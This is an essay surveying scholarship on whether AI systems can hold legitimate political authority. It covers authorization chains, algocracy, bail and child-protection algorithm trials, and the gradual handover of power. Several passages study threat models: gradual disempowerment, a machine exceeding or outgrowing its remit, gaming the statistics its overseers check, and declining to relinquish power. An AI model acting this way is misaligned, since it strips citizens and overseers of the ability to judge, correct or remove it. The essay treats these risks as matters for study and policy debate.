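Erman and Furendal compare the EU's AI Act with Microsoft's internal rules. The EU aims for "trustworthy AI", which they say involves respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Microsoft promises "responsible AI", with fairness, reliability, privacy, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Erman and Furendal admit that such vague ideals are hard to tell apart, and that Microsoft's guidelines may matter more than the Act for the future of AI, given the company's size.

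The difference they care about is where each set of rules comes from. EU citizens elect the European Parliament, which makes it an authorized body. The European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, is a mandated body because it holds its power indirectly, through members appointed by the member states' governments. The Act's authority over developers can therefore be traced back to voters. The authority behind Microsoft's rules can be traced back only to the company, which puts Microsoft in a position similar to that of the retired engineer with the radar.

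The chain also means that a mandated body can pass on only the powers it has. A benefits agency that let an AI system choose the criteria for a benefit, rather than just apply them, would be handing on a power it never had. Whether voters could give a machine the authorized role directly is a separate question.

States can also give mandates to private organisations. Under the Geneva Conventions, they gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how governments apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that other non-state bodies might one day receive such mandates for AI, but they see little prospect of this for companies, whose influence comes from expertise and market power. A company can still be what they call an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as transparency, without being a "democratic agent", which has the standing to decide on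 other people's behalf. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) therefore regard robust legal frameworks as essential, whereas much of the field relies on voluntary principles.

The EU is an awkward example, however, because its own democratic link is weak. Critics have long complained of its "democratic deficit", and Erman and Furendal answer only that a formal connection to citizens exists. That connection is weaker still for the technical standards that developers need before they can follow the Act's general requirements. According to *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, corporate interests account for over half the members of the joint committee responsible for putting the Act into operation. The companies represented include Amazon, Huawei and Microsoft. Microsoft, the comparison's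 example of unauthorized rule-making, therefore helps write the details of the authorized rules. Taking part in such bodies often costs more than a charity or a university department can afford.

Although the objection shows that the EU's chain is weak, Europe's elected representatives can still amend or repeal the Act without the consent of the companies it binds, whereas a user who dislikes Microsoft's principles can only complain or leave. But that power is of little use if the representatives don't know what a committee wrote on their behalf. In Australia, every formal link was in place when Cabinet approved Robodebt on false information. A legitimacy chain must therefore reliably carry information back to those who granted the power, which Erman and Furendal's formal test does not guarantee.

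The chain also leaves out people outside the EU. The EU hopes its rules will set the standard for the rest of the world, and if they do, they will shape the lives of people in Kenya or Brazil who have no vote in Europe. By the test that Microsoft's rules fail, the Act's influence there would also lack legitimacy, even if people there welcomed it.

### Why machines' power may be hard to take back

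Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser in the Biden White House, worry that people will give power to AI, whereas most fears about losing control of AI involve a machine that seizes it. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a computer system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median person. Designing, applying and enforcing rules are cognitive tasks, so such a system would probably be better than most people at governing.

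A school or a ministry would then have good reason to let a capable AI system run one set of rules. If it did that well, people would be tempted to let it choose which tasks to take on, and then to set priorities. Once problems arose faster than people could follow them, they might give it blanket authority to decide. Lazar and Pascal call this "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". Each step would look like an improvement in service, and nobody would ever vote to abolish self-government. They point out that people already defer to much weaker systems, and that human supervisors of automated processes have a poor record of stepping in at critical moments. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal 2023), another version of the essay, adds that AGI would make this deference worse, "perhaps irreversibly so".

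They say little about why it should be irreversible. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which limits how badly institutions can treat them. AI that replaces human labour removes that need, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a state that could do without its people.

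AI could make governments depend less on their citizens. A government that lives on taxes from wages loses money when workers fall ill, emigrate or strike, so it has reason to educate them and listen to them. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, it would lose far less from their absence. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to depend less on their citizens. If AI also replaced police and soldiers, the government would depend less on people who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Citizens could also lose influence over the law if AI systems came to draft and interpret statutes that people could not understand without AI. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is.

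Obvious remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would protect people from poverty but make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Competition would also discourage any one country or company from holding back. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible", since people would have to reverse it with strikes, taxes and refusals that had already stopped working.

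This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, but not every oil-rich country fits the rentier pattern. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Its example suggests, as far as a single country can, that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the best case that the process would not run to completion. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička expects the path to branch, differ between countries and sometimes reverse.

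Jedlička is right that a forecast should not leave out resistance. But his own examples show the limits of resistance, since he says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. People also resist most readily when they can see a loss, and the change Lazar and Pascal describe would feel like better service. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could let a state detect and suppress unrest before it became effective, though this assumes that people would let the situation get that far, which Jedlička disputes.

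Jedlička's discussion of "lock-in" supports a milder version of the premise. Choices often become hard to reverse because people have invested money in them and built routines around them, even if an alternative would be better. He uses the example of railways, where Britain needed an Act of Parliament in 1846 to settle a long conflict over track width, and the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. Governments and companies eventually standardised the track, so dependence on a technology can be undone, but the cost of converting rises as more track is laid.

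How disruptive it is to withdraw an AI system depends on what else is available. England's police could do without their faulty speed cameras, but a benefits agency that had dismissed its caseworkers and lost their knowledge would have nothing to fall back on. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is therefore whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", whatever the law allows. Independent fallback systems, retained experts and rehearsed handovers all make withdrawal less disruptive.

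*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive that no institution would rationally attempt it. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for any real institution, or whether there is one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether crossing it would matter, and describes how people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. That would reassure someone who values results, but someone who values self-government would still see a loss if people lived well but could no longer change how they live.

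Early rules would not be enough on their own to prevent this. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI much stronger than the people around it and asks when institutions would still protect them. In the model, this works only while

AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share that people need

If the AI comes to produce so much that both terms on the left are small by comparison, the protection fails, no matter how early legislators wrote it. The model assumes an AI with wants of its own, which an office's eligibility software lacks. Still, it shows a weakness in the idea that a country can safely delegate once it has passed its laws, because someone must remain able to enforce them.

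### Should the public approve AGI itself?

Lazar and Pascal go further than concluding that rules should precede use. Most proposals for regulating AI concern "guardrails", limits on how companies build it. Lazar and Pascal also want a democratic "greenlight", so that the public decides whether anyone should pursue AGI at all. A few people at a few companies are now making that choice for everyone, and no board of directors can represent all those whose lives it will change.

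They distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control and would not be satisfied with inputs alone, because a company that asks for the public's views still decides which questions to ask. The company will also face many choices, such as which data to train on, in which the public's interest conflicts with the investors'. They expect the investors to win these conflicts, whatever the company's charter says, because tens of billions of dollars are at stake. Even if the public approved of AGI, it would therefore need a well-funded public alternative to the private developers.

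Lazar and Pascal answer the complaint that nobody can stop a technology by citing human cloning, which societies slowed or stopped. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because cloning a person offered little profit and no military advantage, and it was easy to say what the ban covered. AGI would emerge from a series of useful products, and Lazar and Pascal compare defining it to "pinning jello to a wall". It is hard to hold a vote on a threshold that nobody can identify, and one country's refusal would not bind developers in another.

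In principle, though, the demand follows from the premises. Whether to build a machine that can do most human work is a question about a society's aims, so if any question should be decided by an authorized body, this one should. If a legislature debated it and chose to let companies proceed, they would have a kind of approval that they don't get when the legislature never considers the question.

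### Which "before" survives?

The claim about authorization holds up best, because none of the objections shows that an unauthorized decision-maker has the right to bind people. Companies' long history of unelected power is a reason to examine those older cases more closely, and the EU's thin democratic link is a reason to strengthen that link. The authorization requirement is also less demanding than it first appears, since an existing law can authorize a machine's decisions if it really covers what the machine does.

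Democratic rules do not always have to come first. The town council can try its parking software, find the faults and write better rules afterwards, because it can go back to clerks the next morning. Rules do have to come first where going back would be slow or impossible, as when a tax authority closes its offices or a police force hands its patrols to machines. In those cases, binding rules and a tested way of doing without the system need to be in place on the first day. Rules should also come first where a system can do grave harm before anyone notices, unless waiting would do even graver harm. With Robodebt, the government could abandon income averaging as soon as it chose to, but it could not undo what four years of unlawful debts had done to people.

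The premises support the claim about effort least, because they concern rights and risks rather than budgets. A ministry with ten software engineers may learn more about governing AI by running a small system than by drafting rules for systems it has never used. But if expertise costs less to keep than to rebuild, the ministry should pay for people who can do the work without AI before it pays for an AI system to replace them.

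## Could a machine hold legitimate authority?

When a parliament authorizes software to decide benefit claims, the right to rule stays with the parliament. Giving a machine the parliament's own role would go further, because the machine would choose the aims and write the laws. Suppose a country has tried this for ten years, and the machine makes better laws than any parliament by standards every citizen accepts. People live longer, wait less for hospital treatment and pay fairer taxes. Do the citizens have a duty to obey the machine, and do they lose anything by obeying it?

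Real citizens do not share one set of standards. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) treats reasonable disagreement about values as a crucial motivation for giving the public a say in how AI behaves. If some people want faster roads and others want safer ones, nobody can call the machine's speed limit better until they settle that disagreement. The thought experiment favors the machine by assuming they have settled it, so if the machine still has no right to rule, the reason cannot be that it rules badly.

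### The argument from good results

Philosophers who base the right to rule on results have good reason to accept a machine's authority. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) finds the most promising version of their case in Joseph Raz's work. In Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, someone who wants to pay a fair share of tax may get closer by paying the official bill than by working it out alone. They don't need to understand the calculation, but they must be able to judge the tax office's record.

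Human government also has flaws. Slater points out in *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI* that uninformed voters may elect the most persuasive politicians instead of the most competent. Slater discusses the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with legislatures drawn by lot, each dealing with a single issue. Bad results from elections are therefore a reason to look for better lawmakers, but those lawmakers need not be machines.

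The argument from results also supports epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The philosopher David Estlund set out the case for epistocracy in order to resist it, and Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), reconstructs it in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and the legitimacy of public decision-making depends on reaching them.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
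3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
4. Decision-making is therefore more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite has the power.

If a machine replaces the elite, this becomes an argument for obeying the machine. Estlund objects to the third step, which infers a right to give orders from superior knowledge. He calls this the "expert/boss fallacy". He thinks rulers must also justify their power with reasons that the people under it can understand and could not reasonably reject.

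Lazar argues that good aims and methods cannot make up for the wrong holder of power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) supports this view with an everyday example. If you are an excellent investor and your friend spends impulsively, you are not entitled to take over your friend's money, even if you would manage it kindly, carefully and well.

A defender of the machine can reply that the friend could be left alone, whereas a country needs laws, for example to settle which side of the road people drive on. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that living together limits everyone's freedom. They object that some people get to decide for others, and they favour democracy because it gives each citizen equal influence.

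That complaint, which rests on equality between citizens, is weaker against the machine than against an elite. If nobody controls the machine, citizens are equally powerless. In practice, somebody would build it, supply its data and pay for its electricity, and those people would have more power than everyone else. But if the thought experiment removes them too, the complaint has little force. Something must be wrong with having no influence, even when everyone else is in the same position.

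Stone and Mittelstadt note that apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its law against murder, although the regime had no right to rule. Citizens could likewise have excellent reasons to follow the machine's hospital rules without owing the machine obedience. If the machine made a bad law, people who owed it obedience would still have a reason to comply, but people who followed it only for its results would not.

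### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's own argument is about software that people favour for its speed and accuracy. He does not need a robot ruler, since an algocracy can have officials at every desk, as long as algorithms structure and limit what they and the public can do. He also sets aside the familiar worry that governments collect data in secret. His concern is opacity, meaning that people cannot understand the basis for a decision even when they know that software made it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

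1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. That reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher defends the first premise by appealing to the moral equality of citizens. Suppose a tax agency uses software to choose whom to investigate. He thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors the software uses, though they need not follow every calculation. Telling them only that it picks likely evaders is not enough. Because Danaher counts results as well as procedure, he concludes that opaque software reduces legitimacy, but he does not claim that opacity always destroys it.

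Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each item wherever there is space. A book may sit next to a toaster, so workers need directions from the software to find anything. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, and most would agree with it, but they cannot check or change how the system pursues it. Danaher fears that public decision-making could likewise move from systems that are easy to follow to ones that nobody can follow.

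The obvious remedy is to build software that people can understand. Danaher thinks this is possible in principle but sees three obstacles. Companies and governments keep many systems secret. Machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote and that even experts may struggle to interpret. Agencies also add new software to old, so a decision may come from many programs working together. To the objection that programmers are the real rulers, Danaher answers that they may not understand the whole system either, and that if they did, the country would have an epistocracy of programmers.

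The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to resist such systems by sabotaging them. Danaher doubts that they could, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and people depend on it. He also doubts that they should, because software can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and the money pays for public services. Software may also be fairer. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automated profiling can protect minorities from officials' prejudices and suspects that some people dislike it because they could count on human officials to favour them. Danaher does not fully endorse this argument, since software can copy human bias, but he thinks it shows that resistance has a moral downside.

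He then considers four ways to keep the software and preserve people's part in decisions:

- **Human review.** A person could check or overrule the software, as European data protection law already required in many cases. But reviewers cannot check what they cannot understand, and if only experts can understand it, the public must defer to the experts.
- **Enhancement.** Drugs or implants could improve citizens' ability to reason. Modest improvements might reduce the gap between citizens and experts, but no modest improvement would let a person follow a system that combines billions of pieces of data.
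- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens could record officials with their own cameras and devices. This gives them more data without explaining how a decision came about.
- **Partnership with software.** Each citizen could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems, or could even merge with a machine. Danaher considers merging far-fetched, and he points out that most people would depend on somebody else to build their assistant.

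Danaher uses chess to support his doubts about AI assistants. When he wrote in 2016, teams of people and computers played the best games, but strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. Teams did well by deferring to the machine, which is the opposite of taking part. AI assistants are now common, so this remedy is more practical than it was then. But a citizen who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule still has to trust the explanation and the company that trained the chatbot.

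Danaher thinks human review and enhancement might work together. Review would restrict governments to systems that the ablest people can understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to that level. The law could require such review fairly soon, but nobody knows how to enhance people that much. His argument therefore leaves a choice between giving up some of the software's benefits and accepting some loss of legitimacy.

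### Is opacity what makes it wrong?

Danaher's critics have questioned whether opacity is the real problem. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' obligations to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense. A minister who refuses a building permit and hides the reason wrongs the applicant, because ministers have a duty to explain their decisions. It is much less clear that a program can have such a duty or wrong anyone by failing to meet it.

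This is a serious problem for anyone who applies a standard made for human rulers directly to a machine. It is less of a problem in existing governments, where officials decide to use the software and still have the duty to explain. Having no duties does not give the machine a right to rule either, since a storm has no duties and nobody owes it obedience. Volkov concludes only that opponents of algocracy need better grounds, not that algocracy is legitimate.

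One alternative begins with what people need to live under the law as equals. Erman and Furendal cite Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari, who argue that opaque machine learning undermines the publicity that legitimate authority requires. Beyond open government, publicity requires that a court or agency have reasons connecting each decision to the law and the facts of the case, and that the people affected have access to those reasons. Without that access, they cannot tell whether officials are treating them as equals and carrying out what their representatives decided.

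The police can fine a driver for speeding because a camera measured the car at 85 miles per hour, but they cannot fine someone for owning a sports car, even if sports-car owners speed more often than other drivers. Machine learning typically sorts people by their resemblance to past cases, so a system that predicts reoffending can raise a defendant's score because of what similar people did. Even a full explanation of that score might not give the defendant the right kind of reason, one based on their own conduct.

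People are opaque too. A police officer who recognises a suspect may be unable to say how. The public loses no explanation if a camera takes over that task, but it does if software takes over a step that officials used to justify, such as deciding who gets parole. Even then, a government might meet the publicity requirement by giving public reasons for adopting the software and keeping humans in charge of appeals.

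The publicity requirement is therefore a good reason to restrict opaque software in courts and agencies, but it does not exclude every machine. The lawmaker in the thought experiment could publish each bill with a clear and honest explanation, perhaps a better one than parliaments usually provide. If it is still wrong for this machine to rule, the reason must be something other than a lack of publicity.

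### Making one's own laws

Erman and Furendal's demand that people take part as equals rests on an ideal of self-determination. They value democracy for the decisions it produces, but also because it gives people the chance to authorize the rules they must follow. Good laws and clear explanations cannot make up for the loss of that chance, just as a perfectly chosen spouse would not make up for an arranged marriage you never agreed to.

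This explains what is missing when citizens are equal but powerless. It also raises a doubt, because each voter in a large democracy has almost no effect on its laws, and people on the losing side must live by rules they opposed. Self-determination must therefore mean something like sharing in a process that remains open, in which the losers can argue, organise and win next time, rather than getting one's way. Under the machine they could still argue, but they would have no later chance to win.

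It is also not obvious how much self-determination is worth. If the machine's hospital rules saved 10,000 lives a year, some of the people saved might reasonably prefer those rules to a vote. Erman and Furendal's argument shows that the machine would lack the right to rule, but a person could accept that and still think the lives mattered more. Danaher gives weight to both results and procedure, so his view allows such a trade-off, but he warns that people should be sure they can live with it.

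Others reject any such trade. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford accepts AI that measures a car's speed or finds houses in an aerial photograph, but not AI that even suggests which neighbourhoods need more policing. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl's critique of "guardianship", the idea that the wise should rule everyone else. Even if a guardian's aims are good at first, they drift away from what people want, because people change and the guardian does not answer to them.

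That warning applies to the machine with the ten-year record, because citizens may want different things in the eleventh year. Ford's ban on recommendations is harder to defend. Ford fears that officials will accept whatever the software suggests. This does happen, but officials can be just as uncritical of a consultant's report. Ford also argues that machine learning can only project the past into the future. That was a fair description of systems that sort new cases by their resemblance to old ones, but newer models can draft policies that nobody has tried. A ban would deprive citizens of those ideas even when they were free to reject them.

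### When the machine is far more capable

A ten-year record is useful only if people can understand it. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and the ruled. A determined reader can follow even a tedious 200-page court judgment because the judge thinks in broadly the same way. A machine far beyond human ability might reason in ways people could not follow even with full access to its workings. Rost calls this incomprehensibility and distinguishes it from ordinary opacity, which better research tools might fix.

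Central banks know more about money than the legislators who oversee them, but legislators can see whether inflation has met its target, question the governor and appoint somebody else. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. Rost argues that these checks all depend on the overseers being able to judge performance for themselves. If a machine became far enough ahead of people in ability, they would become unable to understand it, hold it to account and contest its decisions, all at once.

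This is a problem for the argument from results too. To judge the machine's record, people would need to know how the country would have done without it, and the machine would have changed too much for them to tell. It could also predict which statistics they would look at and improve those. Eventually, only the machine might be able to tell whether the statistics measured what people cared about. The "standards that every citizen accepts" would then be standards that only the machine could apply.

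Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines people as free when no one has unchecked power to interfere in their lives. By that definition, people are unfree under a kind master who never gives an order. A machine that no human institution could stop would dominate the people it governed even if it treated them perfectly. Redesigning the institutions might not help, because the machine's power would come from its superior ability.

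The conclusion may look rigged, since Rost applies tests from democratic theory to something that could hardly pass them. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that some failures may expose gaps in the theory instead of faults in the machine. A more basic doubt is how much of the machine's thinking people would really be unable to understand. Many answers are hard to find but easy to check. A computer may search millions of bus timetables for the best one, and a passenger can still see whether it gets her to work by nine. Laws are harder to check than timetables, but some of the machine's best ideas might be simple once it had found them. Rost allows that if the problem is ordinary opacity, the objection about understanding becomes a technical problem that research could resolve.

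### Suppose the voters choose the machine

The hardest case for opponents of machine authority is a referendum in which 60 per cent of voters, well informed and under no pressure, choose to make a machine their lawmaker. Opponents would have to explain why voters can authorize 500 politicians to make laws but not a machine.

A yes vote would show that people accepted the machine, and acceptance matters. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis without it. Lünich and Starke (2026), in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, review surveys in which that belief depends partly on how transparent, fair and effective people think the AI is. But such beliefs can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt recall that the public thought well of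 Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. So the vote has to transfer the right to rule as well as show that people accept the machine.

Erman and Furendal reply that the comparison with politicians assumes the agenda is already set. They argue that the people bound by the agenda should deliberate and decide together what goes on it, and that a vote to hand over lawmaking gives that task away. Their brief reply is incomplete, because politicians also put matters on the agenda that no voter raised. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, partly answer this objection by arguing that representatives do not have unequal power over citizens so long as citizens choose them, choose between their programmes and can contest what they do. Whether the machine could meet those conditions depends on what the voters approved.

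| What voters approve | Are good results enough? | Can people see the reasons? | Do people set the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sets bus timetables to serve aims the council chose; the council can cancel it | Yes, if buses improve | Yes, if it explains changes | Yes |
| Software chooses a town's spending priorities; residents can cancel it each year | Yes, if the town does better | Yes, if it publishes honest reasons | Only by rejecting its choices |
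| Software makes all national laws; voters can dismiss it every four years | Yes, while people can judge its record | Doubtful across so many laws | Only at elections |
| Software makes all national laws permanently | Only while the results stay good | Perhaps, but they could not act on them | No |

The permanent grant is the easiest to reject. The 40 per cent who voted no could never overturn the result, and children born after the referendum would live under a ruler they had no chance to refuse. A majority has the right to decide partly because it may become a minority, and this vote would end that possibility. Even someone who cares only about results should want a way to remove the machine in case it gets worse.

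A machine would be much harder to reject as a legitimate authority if it stood for election every four years, competed against human parties on a published programme and left office if it lost. Erman and Furendal would have to say that citizens must help form the agenda, not just choose between finished ones. But choosing between finished agendas is roughly what many voters do now. Either their objection also counts against much of existing democracy, or it depends on the debate in parties, newspapers and campaigns that shapes what politicians offer. The second reading seems better, and on that reading a machine that really responded to such debate could come closer to legitimacy than they suggest.

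However, people would still need to be able to dismiss the machine after it had succeeded. In emergencies, Rome sometimes gave a dictator sweeping powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, the famous example, won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that this worked because the dictator belonged to a society that expected him to leave and could make him suffer if he stayed. A machine might not have either of these reasons to give up power.

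A machine given a limited role could also outgrow it through the step-by-step handover that Lazar and Pascal fear. Rost describes two other ways this could happen. In a pandemic, the machine might exceed its powers, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. It could also often make a good case that its remit was too narrow, since transport affects housing, which affects health.

### What the machine could be allowed to do

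Most of these authors would let the machine in the top row of the table set the bus timetable. Erman and Furendal accept software that decides within a framework set by an authorized body. Stone and Mittelstadt compare this to insurance, where parliament licenses insurers and limits what they can do but does not set each customer's premium. Rost suggests using very capable systems only in fields where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. Ford would probably count the timetable as policy and leave it to people.

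Scholars disagree about what could justify giving a machine more authority. Danaher thinks opacity is what reduces a machine's legitimacy, so understanding it better would help. Erman and Furendal think that even a machine everyone understood could not be the ultimate source of the right to rule. A philosopher who judges authority only by its results would want proof that the results were real, but Rost thinks people may be unable to get that proof from a machine far more capable than they are.

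The country in the thought experiment may not have to choose between good laws and self-government. If the machine can explain why its hospital rules are better, a parliament can debate, amend and pass them, and citizens lose little except time. If it cannot, members of parliament would be voting on trust in the machine. They could still do that for a rule they can test and repeal, such as a new way of managing waiting lists, but they would have much less reason to do it for a law whose effects they could neither measure nor undo.

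## What is the case against waiting for rules?

Debating a machine's proposal before adopting it takes time, and if the proposal would save lives, some people will die while parliament debates it. Anyone deciding whether to wait has to weigh those deaths against the harm that haste can cause, such as the harm to the victims of Robodebt. How much harm waiting does depends first on how well people do the job now.

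### Human officials make bad decisions too

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has written that the American criminal justice system "routinely fails" to deliver justice. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. If software would do better, every month spent on legislation keeps people in jail who could have been safely released.

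Mullainathan co-wrote the best-known study of this, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It used the records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. The judge must by law consider only the risk of release, not the punishment the charge deserves, so the decision is unusually easy to compare with a prediction. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict who would misbehave if released.

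The model is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and because the judge may have noticed something missing from the records, such as a gang tattoo. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore start with people lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was on record, and let the model choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. For defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges, they tried a range of assumptions.

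In these simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to turn up in court. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and jail low-risk people charged with serious ones.

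No judge had used the model, however, and later work has been less encouraging. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk prediction in criminal courts and find mixed results. One reanalysis of the New York data estimated that at least a fifth of judges made systematic mistakes. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where judges erred systematically gave better results. Whether it should make all the decisions depended on how one weighed crime against needless jailing.

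The first randomised trial in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a random subset of bail hearings, the judge received a recommendation based on a simple points score for age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge agreed with the score somewhat more often when shown the recommendation, but made no fewer mistakes. Following the score alone would have been worse, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge. The trial involved few judges and a cruder tool than the New York model, so it doesn't refute the earlier study. But it shows that a prediction can be informative without improving the decision.

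Whether an algorithm makes better decisions than an official depends largely on the official. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

The best evidence for the critics of waiting comes from child protection. In a Colorado county, teams of social workers had a few minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal into foster care, but only for a random selection of the 4,681 reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, linked the cases to hospital records and found 21 per cent fewer admissions for injury among children whose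 teams had access to the score, while the number of investigations stayed the same. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest it saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could think about what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams with it, though they had no algorithm-only group to test this.

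In one year, Senegal's tax authority let inspectors choose half of its audits and a risk-scoring algorithm choose the rest. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report that the algorithm's audits detected 47 per cent less evasion than the inspectors' audits and did not reduce corruption. The records were sparse, and the inspectors knew things that were not in them.

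All these tools predict a single outcome from a short list of facts, whereas large language models can read the whole case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 American federal judges, who had to decide which state's law governed a car accident claim. Kansas capped part of the damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the choice was worth half a million dollars. The judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 followed it every time. In a previous experiment, based on an appeal in a war crimes case, 31 federal judges had favoured a sympathetic defendant over an unsympathetic one, while an older model, GPT-4o, stuck to precedent. But law students had behaved much like GPT-4o, and Posner and Saran (2026) ask in *Judge AI* whether that makes it a better or worse judge. The experiments cannot show whether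 a judge who departs from the letter of the law is being careless, using discretion that the law allows, or avoiding an injustice that lawmakers did not foresee.

So whether machines decide better than officials depends on the task, and a government has to find out for each one. The Colorado and Wisconsin trials show that it can do so under existing law, with officials making every final decision. Waiting several years for a national AI statute before offering social workers that score would have been a mistake. But the trial gives no reason to let the score decide, and the law did not permit that anyway.

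### Nobody knows yet what to regulate

In the 1900s a British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. David Collingridge used the story in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) to illustrate what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing the technology is slow and expensive.

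The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared the following year and had no particular intended use, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If they had passed the first draft quickly, they would have had to amend it almost immediately.

The other half of the dilemma supports acting early. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI governance documents which found that they focus mostly on the late stages of a system's life, when it is already in use. By then developers have made the most important design choices, which are hard to undo through legal remedies. A legislature that waits until it understands AI may therefore be unable to change much.

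The dilemma affects some rules far more than others. A rule that names a technique or a quantity of computing power may be obsolete in two years, while a rule about what an agency owes a person rarely becomes outdated. The fortnightly income rule that Robodebt broke was written long before the software and still applied directly to it. Where uncertainty remains, Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly.

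### Laws take years and new models take months

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were set to start later. Over those 40 months OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties on high-risk systems. California passed its law on the most advanced models much faster. A senator introduced it in January 2025 and the governor signed it that September, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in between. China's regulators, who did not need an elected parliament's approval, took only four months in 2023 to turn a draft on generative AI into binding rules.

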